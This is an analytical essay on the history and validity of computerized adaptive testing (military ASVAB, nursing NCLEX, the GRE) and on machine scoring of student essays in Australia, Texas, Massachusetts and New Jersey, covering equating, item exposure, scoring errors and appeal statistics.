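Fixed tests usually concentrate on questions of average difficulty, so they measure the strongest and weakest candidates poorly. Tim Davey, an ETS research director, told Education Week that a very weak student might find only two or three questions at a suitable level on a conventional test. An adaptive test avoids this by matching its questions to the candidate. The software starts with an estimate of the candidate's ability, usually the average, and looks for the unused question that gives the most information about a candidate at that level, within rules on content and security. It repeats the search each time an answer changes the estimate.

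Early estimates of ability are a weak point of adaptive testing. If a candidate's first answer is correct, the ability that best fits that single answer is infinite. The military's software kept the first estimates reasonable by combining the candidate's answers with a prior assumption about how ability varies among applicants.

### When to stop

The NCLEX, the licensing examination for American nurses, only has to determine who passes. *Repeater Patterns on NCLEX using CAT versus NCLEX using Paper-and-Pencil Testing* (Gorham and Bontempo, 1996) describes the exam's original stopping rule. After a candidate had answered at least 60 scored questions, the software stopped the test once the candidate's estimated ability was more than 1.65 standard errors from the pass mark, which corresponds to a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

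After 60 well-matched questions, the margin is 1.65 × 0.26, or 0.43, so a candidate whose estimate is 0.5 above the pass mark passes at once. A candidate 0.3 above it needs about 121 questions, and one 0.2 above it would need 273. The examination for registered nurses had a maximum of 265 questions, including 15 unscored trial questions (Julian and Bontempo, 1996, *Investigation into Decision Rules for NCLEX Candidates Who Run Out of Time*). Candidates very close to the pass mark could therefore reach the end without a confident decision, and their final estimate then determined whether they passed.

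Under a separate rule, candidates who ran out of time passed only if their estimated ability was above the pass mark after each of their last 60 questions.

### Twenty years of research on the military's test

The most thorough case for accepting an adaptive test comes from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which American military applicants take to qualify for enlistment and for particular jobs. All the services began using a common paper version in 1976, and cheating was a problem almost immediately. Recruiters had targets for high-scoring applicants, so they had a reason to pass questions to applicants, and the test was given at nearly 1,000 sites. An adaptive version looked less vulnerable because applicants would see different questions, and the Department of Defense started a joint project on one in 1979.

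In 1984 Bert Green and four other measurement specialists published technical guidelines for judging adaptive tests. The guidelines grew out of plans for evaluating this project and covered subject matter, the number of abilities the questions measured, difficulty estimates, reliability, validity and practical matters such as the screen. Under them, a test's owner could no longer treat a good correlation with the paper test as sufficient.

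In the first large study, from 1982 to 1984, researchers gave an experimental adaptive version to 7,518 recruits about to train in 23 specialties. The adaptive version predicted their success in training as well as the paper test did, with about 40% fewer questions. Military leaders still insisted that the final version match or exceed the paper test, so researchers built new question pools and repeated the work.

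In one of the later studies, one group took two adaptive forms and another took two paper forms. The correlation between a group's two scores measures reliability. The researchers also estimated how strongly adaptive and paper scores would correlate if neither contained random error. A value of 1 means the two versions measure the same thing, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

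| Subtest | Reliability, adaptive | Reliability, paper | Adaptive–paper correlation without random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Science | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics Knowledge | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Auto and Shop Information | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Coding Speed (not adaptive) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Seven of the ten computer subtests were significantly more reliable than their paper versions, and none was significantly less reliable, although the adaptive ones were about half as long as on paper. Coding Speed, the exception in the last column, was a timed test with the same questions for everyone. Some people had trouble understanding its on-screen instructions. Moving a test to a computer can therefore change what it measures even if the test isn't adaptive.

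Another study randomly assigned Navy recruits to the adaptive or paper version and followed 8,242 of them to the end of technical school. After a statistical correction, the combined score that determines eligibility to enlist correlated with final grades at 0.63 for the adaptive version and 0.62 for the paper one.

### Equating the two versions

The services planned to use both versions at once, with the same pass marks, so they had to convert adaptive scores to the paper scale. Making scores from different tests interchangeable is called equating. The researchers used the equipercentile method, which treats two scores as equal if the same share of comparable people falls below each. On one adaptive form of Paragraph Comprehension, for example, an ability estimate between −0.44 and −0.16 became a paper score of 10 out of 15.

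The method needs groups of equal ability, so the researchers assigned applicants to versions at random. They did this twice, because people may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. In 1988 about 8,000 applicants took one of the versions as an experiment, and the researchers built a provisional conversion table from their results. They used that table to give official scores in a second round, which ran from September 1990 to April 1992 and included 10,379 applicants. They then recalculated the table from the second group's results.

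The *CAT-ASVAB* page on the Official ASVAB website now tells applicants that equated scores from the adaptive and paper versions "have exactly the same meaning". That is a little too strong, because equating matches the scores of all applicants together but doesn't guarantee a match within each group. On Auto and Shop Information, women who took the adaptive version averaged 42.1, almost a quarter of a standard deviation below the 44.4 average for women who took the paper version.

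The researchers found two likely causes. The paper questions required more reading, which helped women because they did relatively better at reading than at mechanical knowledge. The adaptive version also measured mechanical knowledge more precisely, which widened the gap between men and women. The Defense Manpower Data Center suggests that a purer measure could be more valid, but the Navy study doesn't support this, since its adaptive subtest correlated with school grades at 0.31 and the paper one at 0.43. With so many comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

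The researchers estimated that the lower scores would disqualify only three female Navy recruits among the 7,500 applicants they planned to test. This estimate is reassuring, but it covers only Navy recruits entering jobs that used the subtest, not women in the other services.

### From good evidence to adoption

By 1990 the researchers considered the adaptive ASVAB almost ready technically, but it had little support from the officials who would have to pay for it. A 1988 analysis had cast doubt on whether it was worth the cost, and most people involved in the ASVAB wanted to pause the programme. Captain James Kinney, a new Navy manager with a background in recruiting, then pushed for a limited trial. Senior recruiting managers visited sites using the test and became supporters.

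The trial began in June 1992 at a handful of testing stations, with five others as controls. About 65% of recruiters at the adaptive sites said the new test saved them 30 to 90 minutes per session. The Los Angeles station, which had partly burned down in that year's riots, used the test as a temporary measure, and its commander then asked to keep it. In May 1993 a Defense Department committee approved the test for all the main stations. The psychometric studies were necessary, but would probably not have secured approval without a trial that showed recruiters and station staff what they would gain.

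### The nursing boards' changeover

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the NCLEX, decided in 1988 to develop an adaptive version. In NCSBN's history of the project (2018), one participant remembers people asking, "Why do we have to be first ones to jump off the cliff?" About 190,000 candidates a year had to wait for one of the paper exam's two annual sittings, and the exam took registered-nurse candidates two days. Wendt (1999), in *Testing Smarter with Technology*, reports that the adaptive version took at most five hours, was available almost daily, and provided results within 48 hours.

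The boards expected failed candidates to sue, so they published a collection of papers on the legal aspects of adaptive testing in 1991. They also ran field tests and a large final trial. The examination now took one day, was on a computer and used adaptive questions, and any of these changes might affect a candidate's result. To separate the effects, the final trial compared one-day with two-day versions, and adaptive tests with computer tests that had a fixed order of questions. Gorham and Bontempo report that the adaptive and paper examinations were comparable.

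NCSBN's *1993 Book of Reports* (1993) shows that the board of directors also took the sensible precaution of asking members to adopt written "Go/No Go" criteria before the changeover. Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result afterwards. The adaptive NCLEX replaced the paper version on April 1, 1994.

Gorham and Bontempo later compared 43,847 registered-nurse candidates from the paper years with 19,119 from the first two adaptive years, all of whom had failed at least once.

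| Attempt | Passed on paper | Passed on adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Third | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 31.8% | 30.7% |
| Fifth | 18.8% | 19.7% |

The similarity is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the military's randomised studies because the candidates took the examination in different years. Equal pass rates could also hide differences in who passed. Candidates' scores on different attempts correlated at an average of 0.69 on paper but only 0.42 on the adaptive test. Gorham and Bontempo expected a drop because the adaptive scores had larger standard errors. An examination that stops once it is clear whether a candidate has passed or failed doesn't need precise scores, but its scores would be a poor way to rank nurses.

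### The memorised GRE

ETS introduced its adaptive GRE in November 1993, and Kaplan, a test-preparation company, soon showed that the test's questions were not secure. Kaplan had heard from clients that lists of questions were available, so it sent 20 employees to take the test once each and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that together they collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. ETS suspended the adaptive GRE for the last week of December 1994, then offered it less often for several months.

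The paper GRE had new questions at each of its four annual sittings, but the computer version ran almost every day and reused its questions. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a campaign group that opposes much standardised testing, draws on documents from ETS's copyright lawsuit against Kaplan. ETS used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months. Meanwhile, it told the New York State Senate that the GRE programme used many pools at the same time. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers warned that groups of candidates might memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

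Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, pointed out that coaching companies would profit if computer testing disappeared, and said there was no evidence that anyone's result was false. Kaplan had an interest in the outcome, but the weakness it found was real. In her deposition, Cole conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

The problem returned in another form in 2002. Websites in Chinese and Korean were publishing questions, so ETS withdrew the computer test in the affected countries. According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), ETS had investigated partly because graduate-school deans complained that some applicants' English was much worse than their scores suggested. Once again, evidence from outside the test had revealed a fault that did not show up in the scores.

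### Controlling item exposure

A question's exposure is the share of candidates who see it. Adaptive software tends to overexpose its best questions. If it always starts from the same estimate and picks the most informative question, every candidate gets the same first question and one of only two second questions.

The military used a method that Sympson and Hetter devised in 1985. Researchers set a maximum exposure rate, then simulate many tests and count how often the software selects each question. Suppose the limit is one-third and the software selects a question for 80% of candidates. In the real test, the software shows that question only 42% of the times it selects it, since 0.42 × 80% is about one-third. Otherwise it sets the question aside and tries the next best. Holding back one question increases the use of others, so the researchers repeat the simulation until the exposure rates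 settle. For Paragraph Comprehension, the exposure rate of the most-used question fell from 100% to 54% after one adjustment and settled at about 36%.

How much precision is lost depends on how good the substitute questions are. In the one-parameter model, a question whose difficulty is half a unit from the candidate's ability still gives 94% as much information as a perfect match. In the military's simulations, exposure control barely reduced precision on Arithmetic Reasoning. The loss was more noticeable on Paragraph Comprehension for people of average ability.

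Exposure limits do much less to stop an organised group. If each question has an exposure of *p* and the software chooses at random, *n* people together see a share of the pool equal to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an exposure of 7%, 20 people would see about 77% of the questions, close to what Kaplan collected. Dividing the questions among several pools helps. With ten pools in random rotation and an exposure of 20% within each pool, each question's overall exposure is 2%, and 20 people would see about a third of all the questions.

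Protection therefore requires many more questions, and each must be tried out on real candidates before it counts. Wendt adds that beyond about 3,000 questions nobody can know the whole pool. On a paper test, an expert can notice that one question gives away the answer to another. An adaptive test needs detailed labels on its questions so the software can keep such pairs apart. Even a large pool becomes less useful once people share its contents, much as leaked test material can inflate an AI system's results.

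### Scores that went wrong for individuals

In 2000, the Chronicle of Higher Education reported that ETS had found flaws in how the online GRE rated some students (cited in Chang, 2013, *Psychometrics Behind Computerized Adaptive Testing*). A complaint from two years earlier suggests how such a flaw could arise. Amy Cuddy, who was applying for graduate study in psychology, scored 300 out of 800 on the computer version of the analytical section, then 690 on paper a month later. According to *Testing ETS* (Hoff, 1999), she explained that she had answered the early questions correctly, spent too long on the harder ones that followed, and then guessed as time ran out, and that her wrong guesses lowered the test's estimate of her ability.

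One person's retest can't prove that explanation, and guessing at the end loses marks on paper too. But a candidate with a paper test can skip the hard questions and answer the easy ones first, which an adaptive test doesn't allow. In the model, each wrong answer also counts as evidence of low ability, even if the candidate had no time to read the question. ETS cancelled Cuddy's computer scores and paid her $357. In late 1999 it announced $6 million to $8 million of research on its adaptive tests, partly to help candidates who have to guess at the end.

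A different error affected the GMAT in February and March 2000. ETS's system counted some answered questions as unanswered, and correcting the mistake raised scores by up to 80 points on a scale from 200 to 800. According to FairTest, the error affected 3% of the candidates in those months, and they didn't hear about it until December. Better psychometrics would not have prevented this processing fault.

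The GRE's average results would not have revealed Cuddy's problem. ETS officials said adaptive scores were more reliable than paper ones, and that could be true overall even if the method failed badly for a few people. An owner has to check average reliability and also look for unusual patterns of answers and times.

### Objections from candidates and the public

Many candidates disliked being unable to return to earlier questions. Developers replied that each answer determines the next question. They also had a security concern that a candidate could deliberately answer wrongly, receive a series of easy questions and then go back to correct everything. The candidate would then have a perfect record on easy questions, which is weak evidence of ability.

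But the restriction was a design choice, and test owners have since relaxed it. The GRE has adapted by section since 2011, so candidates can move around within a section before the software chooses the next one. An older introduction, *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, notes that moving people between blocks of questions can work about as well as more sophisticated methods. The current GMAT still adapts after every question but lets candidates change up to three answers per section.

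Unequal test lengths also looked unfair, because one nurse could pass after 60 scored questions while another had to answer 250. Defenders reply that a fixed-length test measures some people more precisely than others, and that a longer test gives borderline candidates more chances to show what they can do. This is a good argument, but the 95% rule is less strict than it sounds, because the software checks it after every question from the 60th onward. A candidate slightly below the pass mark therefore gets many chances to pass through a lucky run, and the overall risk of a wrong early pass can exceed 5%.

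Adaptive tests can also feel discouraging, since even strong candidates get about half the questions wrong. In the military's trial, about 1,500 applicants at adaptive sites and a similar number at paper sites answered questionnaires. The adaptive group was slightly less positive about difficulty and anxiety, but slightly more positive about fairness, length and fatigue. *Guidelines for Computer Testing* quotes a recruit in an earlier trial as saying, "It's faster, it's funner, and it's more easier."

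The hardest objection to answer is that ordinary people can't follow the scoring. Military recruiters couldn't see how a test with 16 questions could produce a score of 35 correct answers. The 35 was the equivalent score on the longer paper test. The testing specialist James Popham called the technology "opaque" to the public and policymakers. Davey replied that conventional tests only seem simple, because many use the same models as adaptive tests to keep scores comparable from year to year. He is right about the statistics, but a candidate can at least count the correct answers on a paper test.

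### Adaptive tests in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils in grades 3 to 8 every year in reading and mathematics. The US Department of Education decided that adaptive tests did not qualify, because they could give a pupil questions from a higher or lower grade. Idaho was developing an adaptive test when the department ruled it out. South Dakota made its adaptive test voluntary and went back to paper for its official test, and Oregon postponed its plans.

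Officials feared that schools would quietly lower their expectations for weaker pupils. Education Week found that testing specialists considered the decision misguided, since a developer can restrict an adaptive test to questions from one grade. The department said it would consider such a test. But the restricted test would lose some of the method's main advantage, its precision for pupils far above or below the average.

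Congress resolved the dispute in December 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The act lets states use adaptive tests that include questions from other grades, provided the test still measures each pupil against the standards for the pupil's own grade. This addresses the officials' concern, because a pupil can answer easier questions without being held to a lower standard.

As of 2026, adaptive testing is routine in the United States. The NCLEX, the computer version of the ASVAB and the GMAT adapt after each question, while the GRE adapts by section. Hoff predicted in 1999 that the SAT, the college admissions test, would stay on paper for a long time, and most American students took it on paper until 2024, when it became digital and adaptive. Several states use adaptive tests in schools, including New Jersey, where a machine also scores the writing.

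## Phasing in machine scoring, catching errors and hearing appeals

New Jersey planned to have a machine score most of the writing in its new adaptive tests and to have people score about a quarter of it. A test owner can't work out that split from agreement statistics. Anyone who introduces machine scoring must decide what role the machine will have, which answers people will also read, how many of those to pick at random, and who can demand a second score. School systems have made these choices very differently.

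| Place | Machine's role | What people score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, planned for 2018 | Second rater beside a human | Every essay | Ministers refused in December 2017 |
| Texas, since December 2023 | Sole rater for about three-quarters of written answers | Uncertain or unusual answers and a random sample | Districts sued and lost; thousands of scores rose on appeal |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | Sole rater for about 90% of essays | A 10% check | About 1,400 wrong scores, reported by a teacher |
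| New Jersey, 2026 | Sole rater for most writing | Unusual or borderline answers, an expected 25% | Results took nearly five months |
| England, 2026 | Never the sole or primary marker | Every answer | The regulator encourages trials in quality assurance |

### Australia's 2015 evaluation

Australia tests pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 through the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN). *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* (Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, 2018) reports that there were about 900,000 writing scripts, which took several months to mark. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which runs the tests, wanted to move them online and return results soon enough for teachers to use them.

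ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015) compared four engines, all from companies that had entered the Hewlett competition. ACARA gave the companies 1,014 essays with two sets of human marks for training, then 339 essays without marks as a test. Each essay got separate marks on ten criteria, such as audience, ideas and punctuation. On the total score, the weighted kappa was 0.79 between the two humans and ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 between an engine and a human. ACARA concluded that the engines marked as well as humans or better, on both the total and the separate criteria.

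The evidence was weaker than that. With only 339 essays, the kappa of 0.72 had a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.82, so the engine could have been much worse than a human without the study showing it. ACARA also stated, wrongly, that the intervals for humans and engines overlapped on every criterion. On punctuation, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.77 (0.71 to 0.81), while one engine's scores correlated with the first human's at 0.64 (0.58 to 0.70).

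A bigger problem was that pupils in all four year levels wrote on the same topic. Essays averaged 118 words in Year 3 and 371 in Year 9, and the median mark rose from 19.2 to 33.3. A machine could therefore get much of its agreement with human markers just by telling younger pupils' essays from older pupils'. Suppose marks within each year level had a standard deviation of 6, the levels were equally large, and the medians were also the averages. A machine that correlated with humans at only 0.60 within each level would then correlate at 0.78 overall. Two humans who correlated at 0.70 within each level would reach 0.83, so pooling the levels would cut the machine's shortfall from 0.10 to less than 0.06.

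### Perelman's critique and the ministers' refusal

Perelman, the critic of the Hewlett competition, explains in *Reports and media coverage* that a teachers' union, the New South Wales Teachers Federation, asked him to respond to ACARA's study. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) objected that ACARA had used a convenience sample, tested one persuasive topic and no stories, and not checked for unfairness to particular groups. The sample was too small for such a check. He put it at about 110 essays per year level, but 339 essays across four year levels is about 85 each, which strengthens his case. The real tests had also changed since ACARA collected the essays, with one topic for Years 3 and 5 and another for Years 7 and 9.

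Perelman's most interesting objection concerned the Lexile Writing Analyser, an engine that measures how complex a text is, regardless of the question. It still matched human marks for audience and ideas, perhaps because pupils who write complex sentences also tend to have good ideas. But a teacher could then raise marks by training pupils to write complex sentences without improving their ideas.

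He wanted much more evidence before ACARA used any engine, even alongside a human: proof that it measured the right qualities, tests on different linguistic groups, studies of stories and of the new topics, and work by independent investigators. A union that opposed the plan commissioned his report, but readers can check most of these objections against ACARA's own paper.

Meanwhile, the politicians had been moving towards a cautious trial. The Education Council's *Communiqué* (2017) records that on 15 September the federal, state and territory education ministers agreed in principle to have both a computer and a person score every online essay in 2018. They asked for a costed proposal by December. ACARA planned for a senior human marker to resolve differences between the two scores. According to ABC News, it had already hired Pacific Metrics, an American company, to mark the 2018 essays.

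Perelman's report is dated 1 October. The ministers decided against machine scoring in December, and the decision became public in January. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* quotes ACARA as saying that the decision was meant to "allay" concerns. ACARA still thought machine scoring could be viable, and the ministers were open to reconsidering if further research supported it. Stanley Rabinowitz, ACARA's chief executive, had promised that a person would mark every essay, as The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped* reports, but the ministers still rejected the plan.

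### The favourable report of January 2018

The further research that ACARA had promised in 2015 came out in January 2018, a month after the refusal, and was much better than the first study. Lazendic and colleagues used more than 11,000 essays on 12 topics, four of them for stories, with separate topics for younger and older pupils. They judged Pacific Metrics' engine, CRASE, by limits that included two of the Williamson criteria, and concluded that it was as consistent as experienced human markers on 11 topics. It failed several criteria on the remaining topic, a story task that the human markers had also found difficult.

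Researchers also tested whether CRASE could be gamed. They altered existing essays to make 84 new ones, of which 46 had changes meant to inflate the score. CRASE raised its score for 11 of these and expert markers raised theirs for ten. Five essays were in both groups, so the changes inflated CRASE's score but not the experts' for six of the 46. The true number may be higher, because a total had to change by more than four points to count, and CRASE had been trained on some of the altered essays. Repeating paragraphs in a short, good essay raised the machine's score but not the human's. The same trick had worked on e-rater in 2001.

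Lazendic and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't have enough essays to compare demographic groups. The research also wasn't independent, because Rabinowitz was one of the three authors and Pacific Metrics did most of the statistical analysis of its own engine.

Even a larger and more independent study of this kind would not have settled the main dispute. Such a study tests whether a machine and a person give the same marks to essays that pupils wrote for people. The teachers were worried about what pupils would write, and what schools would teach, once everyone knew a machine was marking. ACARA had promised in 2015 to investigate this, but it couldn't do so with essays from pupils who had no reason to write for a machine. The trial planned for 2018 might have provided some evidence at little risk, because a person would also have read every essay. The ministers kept teachers' trust by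 refusing the trial, but they lost a chance to find out whether the teachers were right.

### Texas changes the test and the scoring

Texas went much further with less public preparation. In 2023 it redesigned its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Education Agency expected machine scoring to save $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Texas Tribune. The Austin Chronicle later reported a net saving of about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024.

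The agency trains its engine on 3,000 answers that people have scored twice. The engine first scores every answer written in English, and people then rescore about a quarter of them. Some are chosen at random, and others because the engine scored them with low confidence or because they contain a lot of slang or words from other languages. Staff review the results every day. If the engine departs too far from human scores, the agency says it will stop scoring, reprogram the engine and rescore all the affected answers.

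Sending difficult answers to people corrects scores where the machine is likely to be wrong, while checking a random sample estimates how often it is wrong overall, including when it is confident. An owner who combines the two sets of answers when calculating agreement will make the machine look worse than it is, and one who checks only difficult answers will miss its confident mistakes.

Texas first used the system in December 2023, the month it released the details. The superintendent of the Lewisville school district, Lori Rapp, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros on written answers. Zeros also rose across the state. The agency attributed the rise partly to a rule change. In December 2022 only blank answers could get a zero, but the new rules also allowed zeros for answers that were incoherent or lacked evidence. The agency also said that most pupils who take the December test have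 already failed or done badly, so they perform differently from first-time candidates.

The new scoring rules are a plausible cause. The second reason is less convincing, because most December candidates were presumably retaking the test in 2022 as well, and Lewisville's pupils were taking it for the first time. The test and the scoring method both changed between the two Decembers, so comparing the totals could not separate their effects. The nursing boards avoided this problem by testing each change separately. Texas could have had people rescore a random sample of the machine's zeros without telling them the machine's score. It could also have run the machine on answers from spring 2023, which people had scored after the redesign.

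### The court's ruling

Several districts sued in 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the new scores. An appeals court ruled against them on 3 July 2025. It found that they had shown no evidence that the automated scoring was invalid or unreliable, The Texas Tribune reported. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in pupils' achievement rather than a fault in the scoring.

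The ruling settled what the state was allowed to do. It is weaker evidence that the machine scored accurately, because the districts had to prove that something was wrong, and the agency was much better placed to run the necessary experiments.

The districts' main evidence was the number of scores that rose when people rescored the answers. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether a machine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is true when one extra reader rescores one answer. Several independent readers who don't know the earlier scores could provide a much better standard for judging them, but the appeals process doesn't produce one.

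### Why appeals can't measure the error rate

Parents and districts in Texas can ask for a person to rescore a test. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises, and the agency never lowers a score. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. In 2024, scores rose on about 43% of the more than 4,600 tests it submitted.

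At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 tests. Seven pupils went from failing to passing in English, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial course. But the Dallas results don't show that the machine scored a third of all the district's essays too low, because the district chose which tests to submit and the agency could only raise scores.

Suppose a machine scores 10,000 essays without bias. A human would give 6,000 of them the same score, 2,000 a higher one and 2,000 a lower one. Teachers recognise and appeal half of the essays that a human would score higher. They also appeal 10% of the rest.

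| Score a human would give | Essays | Appeals | Result of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2,000 | 1,000 | Score rises |
| The same | 6,000 | 600 | No change |
| Lower | 2,000 | 200 | No change |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,800 | 56% rise |

More than half of the appeals succeed, although the machine is right on average and would agree exactly with a human on 60% of essays. The 2,000 essays that it scored too high don't appear among the appeals. If teachers were less selective about which scores they appealed, a smaller share of appeals would succeed with the same machine.

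The $50 fee for each unsuccessful request also affects the figures. Dallas's unsuccessful requests in 2025 would have cost it about $176,000. The principal of the high school doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the fee themselves. Errors are therefore more likely to be found in districts that can afford to make requests.

Across Texas, schools and parents had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring by the end of July 2025, and nearly 6,200 scores had risen. The agency emphasised that this was a small share of all tests. But the 6,200 includes only tests that someone asked to have rescored, so it doesn't show how many of the others would have risen. Nor can we assume that the others would have risen at the same 28% rate. The agency also said that the requests included answers scored by people, so the figure doesn't isolate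 the machine's errors.

The third-grade results deserve an investigation. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% of them rose, compared with about 30% of the other tests it submitted. Nearly 40% of the third-grade tests rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade requests succeeded. The fee and the ban on lowering scores were the same in every grade, so they don't explain the difference. Schools might have chosen which third-grade essays to submit more carefully. If they didn't, either the engine had trouble with young children's writing or the people who rescored it used a different standard.

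A random sample could show whether the machine has a general fault or misscored only a few essays. If it makes a serious error on about 2% of essays, Texas could measure that rate to within about half a percentage point by having readers score 3,000 randomly chosen essays without knowing the machine's score. It would need a sample of that size for each grade, which is a modest task for a state that tests millions of pupils.

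### Which of the later changes concerned essays

The Texas Education Agency (2026) has since announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, it would automatically rescore long written answers in reading and language arts when a pupil was within one point of the next performance level. These pupils no longer need a parent or district to pay for an appeal. For the first round, the agency also gave districts a report comparing the old and new scores in two high-school English courses. That comparison is more informative than appeal results because teachers didn't choose the essays, though it covers only pupils near a boundary.

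The new rule would miss many of the worst errors, because a pupil who lost four points might be too far below the boundary for an automatic rescore. And if scores can still only rise, rescoring would not correct the results of pupils who passed by luck. That may be reasonable for a school test, but on a nursing examination, where an undeserved pass could harm patients, the owner would also need to recheck people just above the pass mark.

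Appeals were also changing schools' results. After the Arlington district had its tests rescored, 38 of its campuses received higher scores in December 2025, and some schools' ratings rose from an F to a D. Even a small correction can matter because a school with repeated failing grades can face a state takeover.

A similar announcement in the summer of 2026 concerned "text entry" responses, in which a pupil types a number, word or short phrase, rather than essays. About 27,200 pupils gained credit on the reading tests after a review of more than 1.6 million exams, and nine campuses and five districts got better ratings. For example, experts might give credit for "ferst" when the correct answer was "first". The Texas Tribune quotes an agency spokesman as saying that the essay engine had graded none of the corrected answers. The review shows that fixed rules for short answers can also be too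 strict, but it is not evidence of how accurately the machine scores essays.

### The missed errors in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, a machine scored about 750,000 essays for the 2025 state tests. People checked 10% of them, but a teacher still had to point out that something was wrong. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes how the teacher, at an elementary school in Lowell, compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores in July and reported the mismatch to the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The machine had given the third essay zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

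The testing contractor, Cognia, traced the problem to a temporary technical fault and by early August had rescored the affected essays, about 1,400 in 145 districts. The state education department described this as an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays divided among 145 districts is almost ten each.

If the 10% check was a random sample, it should have contained about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. Even a sample of 1,600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. People had therefore almost certainly scored some of these essays and disagreed with the machine. But 140 essays are only 0.19% of the 75,000 checked. If humans and the machine normally gave the same score to 70% of essays, the fault could have lowered that figure only to 69.9%. If it took three points off every affected essay, the average machine score would have dropped by less than 0.006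 points. Nobody could have noticed changes that small in a summary of agreement.

The fault would have been much easier to see in a list of the largest disagreements. Suppose a gap of four points or more normally occurs in one essay out of 2,000. The sample would then contain about 37 such gaps. If half of the faulty essays had gaps that large, they would add about 70 more, nearly tripling the total. One person could read all of them in a day or two and would soon find a competent essay with a score of zero.

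Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger check would have corrected more essays, but it would hardly have made the fault more visible in the averages. A 20% sample would contain about 280 faulty essays out of 150,000, which is still 0.19%. Separating the results by day might have helped more, because the fault was temporary. If scoring was spread evenly over 30 days and all the errors happened on one of them, they would make up 5.6% of that day's checks. The state could also have a person review every long answer that receives a zero, whatever the engine's confidence.

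One safeguard did work in Massachusetts, which gives districts preliminary scores and time to report problems before it releases full results to families. Teachers know their pupils' writing, so they can spot an error that looks unremarkable in a table of scores. But few people complain when a score is too high, so teachers can't be the only safeguard.

### New Jersey's gradual move to machine scoring

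In about 2016, New Jersey began having one human and one machine score each piece of writing, and called in a second human when the two scores differed widely. In 2025 a machine alone scored about 90% of the essays, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. Cambium, the company that runs the new adaptive tests, expected to send 25% of responses to people in 2026. If that estimate was right, people read a larger share of the writing in 2026 than in 2025.

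The state says the engine learns from human scores on practice tests, isn't generative AI, and is regularly checked against human scores. It refers unusual or borderline answers to people. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consulting firm, said he was comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of writing if there were human backups. Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wanted a person to reread the writing of any pupil who failed. Beatty's proposal would protect pupils from undeserved fails, the most harmful kind of error, at a limited cost, but like the Texas rule it would not correct undeserved passes.

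The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the writing test has only one task. A good score on another task therefore can't make up for a bad one. Pupils who fail the graduation test can still graduate by other routes, including alternative tests and an appeal based on a portfolio of their work. These routes can let a pupil who got a wrong score graduate without anyone having to prove that the score was wrong.

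Results came slowly in the first year of machine scoring. Pupils took the main tests in April and May, but districts had to wait until September because the state first had to set new pass marks. Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards on new state test* (2026) reports that districts complained the delay would hold up extra help for pupils. State officials also warned against comparing the results directly with those of earlier years. The warning is sensible, but it means a sudden rise or fall can't be taken as a sign of a scoring fault. The state expects to release the spring 2027 results by the end of June.

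An owner can also go back to human scoring. New Hampshire did so temporarily in 2024, after using machines to score most essays for at least five years (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). This is possible only while enough trained people are available.

### English-language tests bring people back

Commercial English tests rely on machine scoring more than most school tests do. One of the best known is the Pearson Test of English (PTE) Academic, which many universities and the Australian and British immigration authorities have accepted as proof of English proficiency. Software suits the test because its users want fast results and candidates in different countries take it throughout the year.

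Pearson nevertheless decided to use more human marking. Pearson (2025) announced in July that human experts would work alongside AI to detect copied or unoriginal responses. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, both a person and the software now score the content of seven of the 22 question types. Pearson says candidates who give genuine answers won't notice a difference.

The change makes sense given that memorised text may have inflated e-rater's scores on the GRE. Pearson had a commercial reason to minimise human marking, so its decision is good evidence that software alone was not catching enough copied answers. Acceptance by a university or government is weaker evidence about a test's scoring, since an institution may accept a test mainly because it is convenient for applicants.

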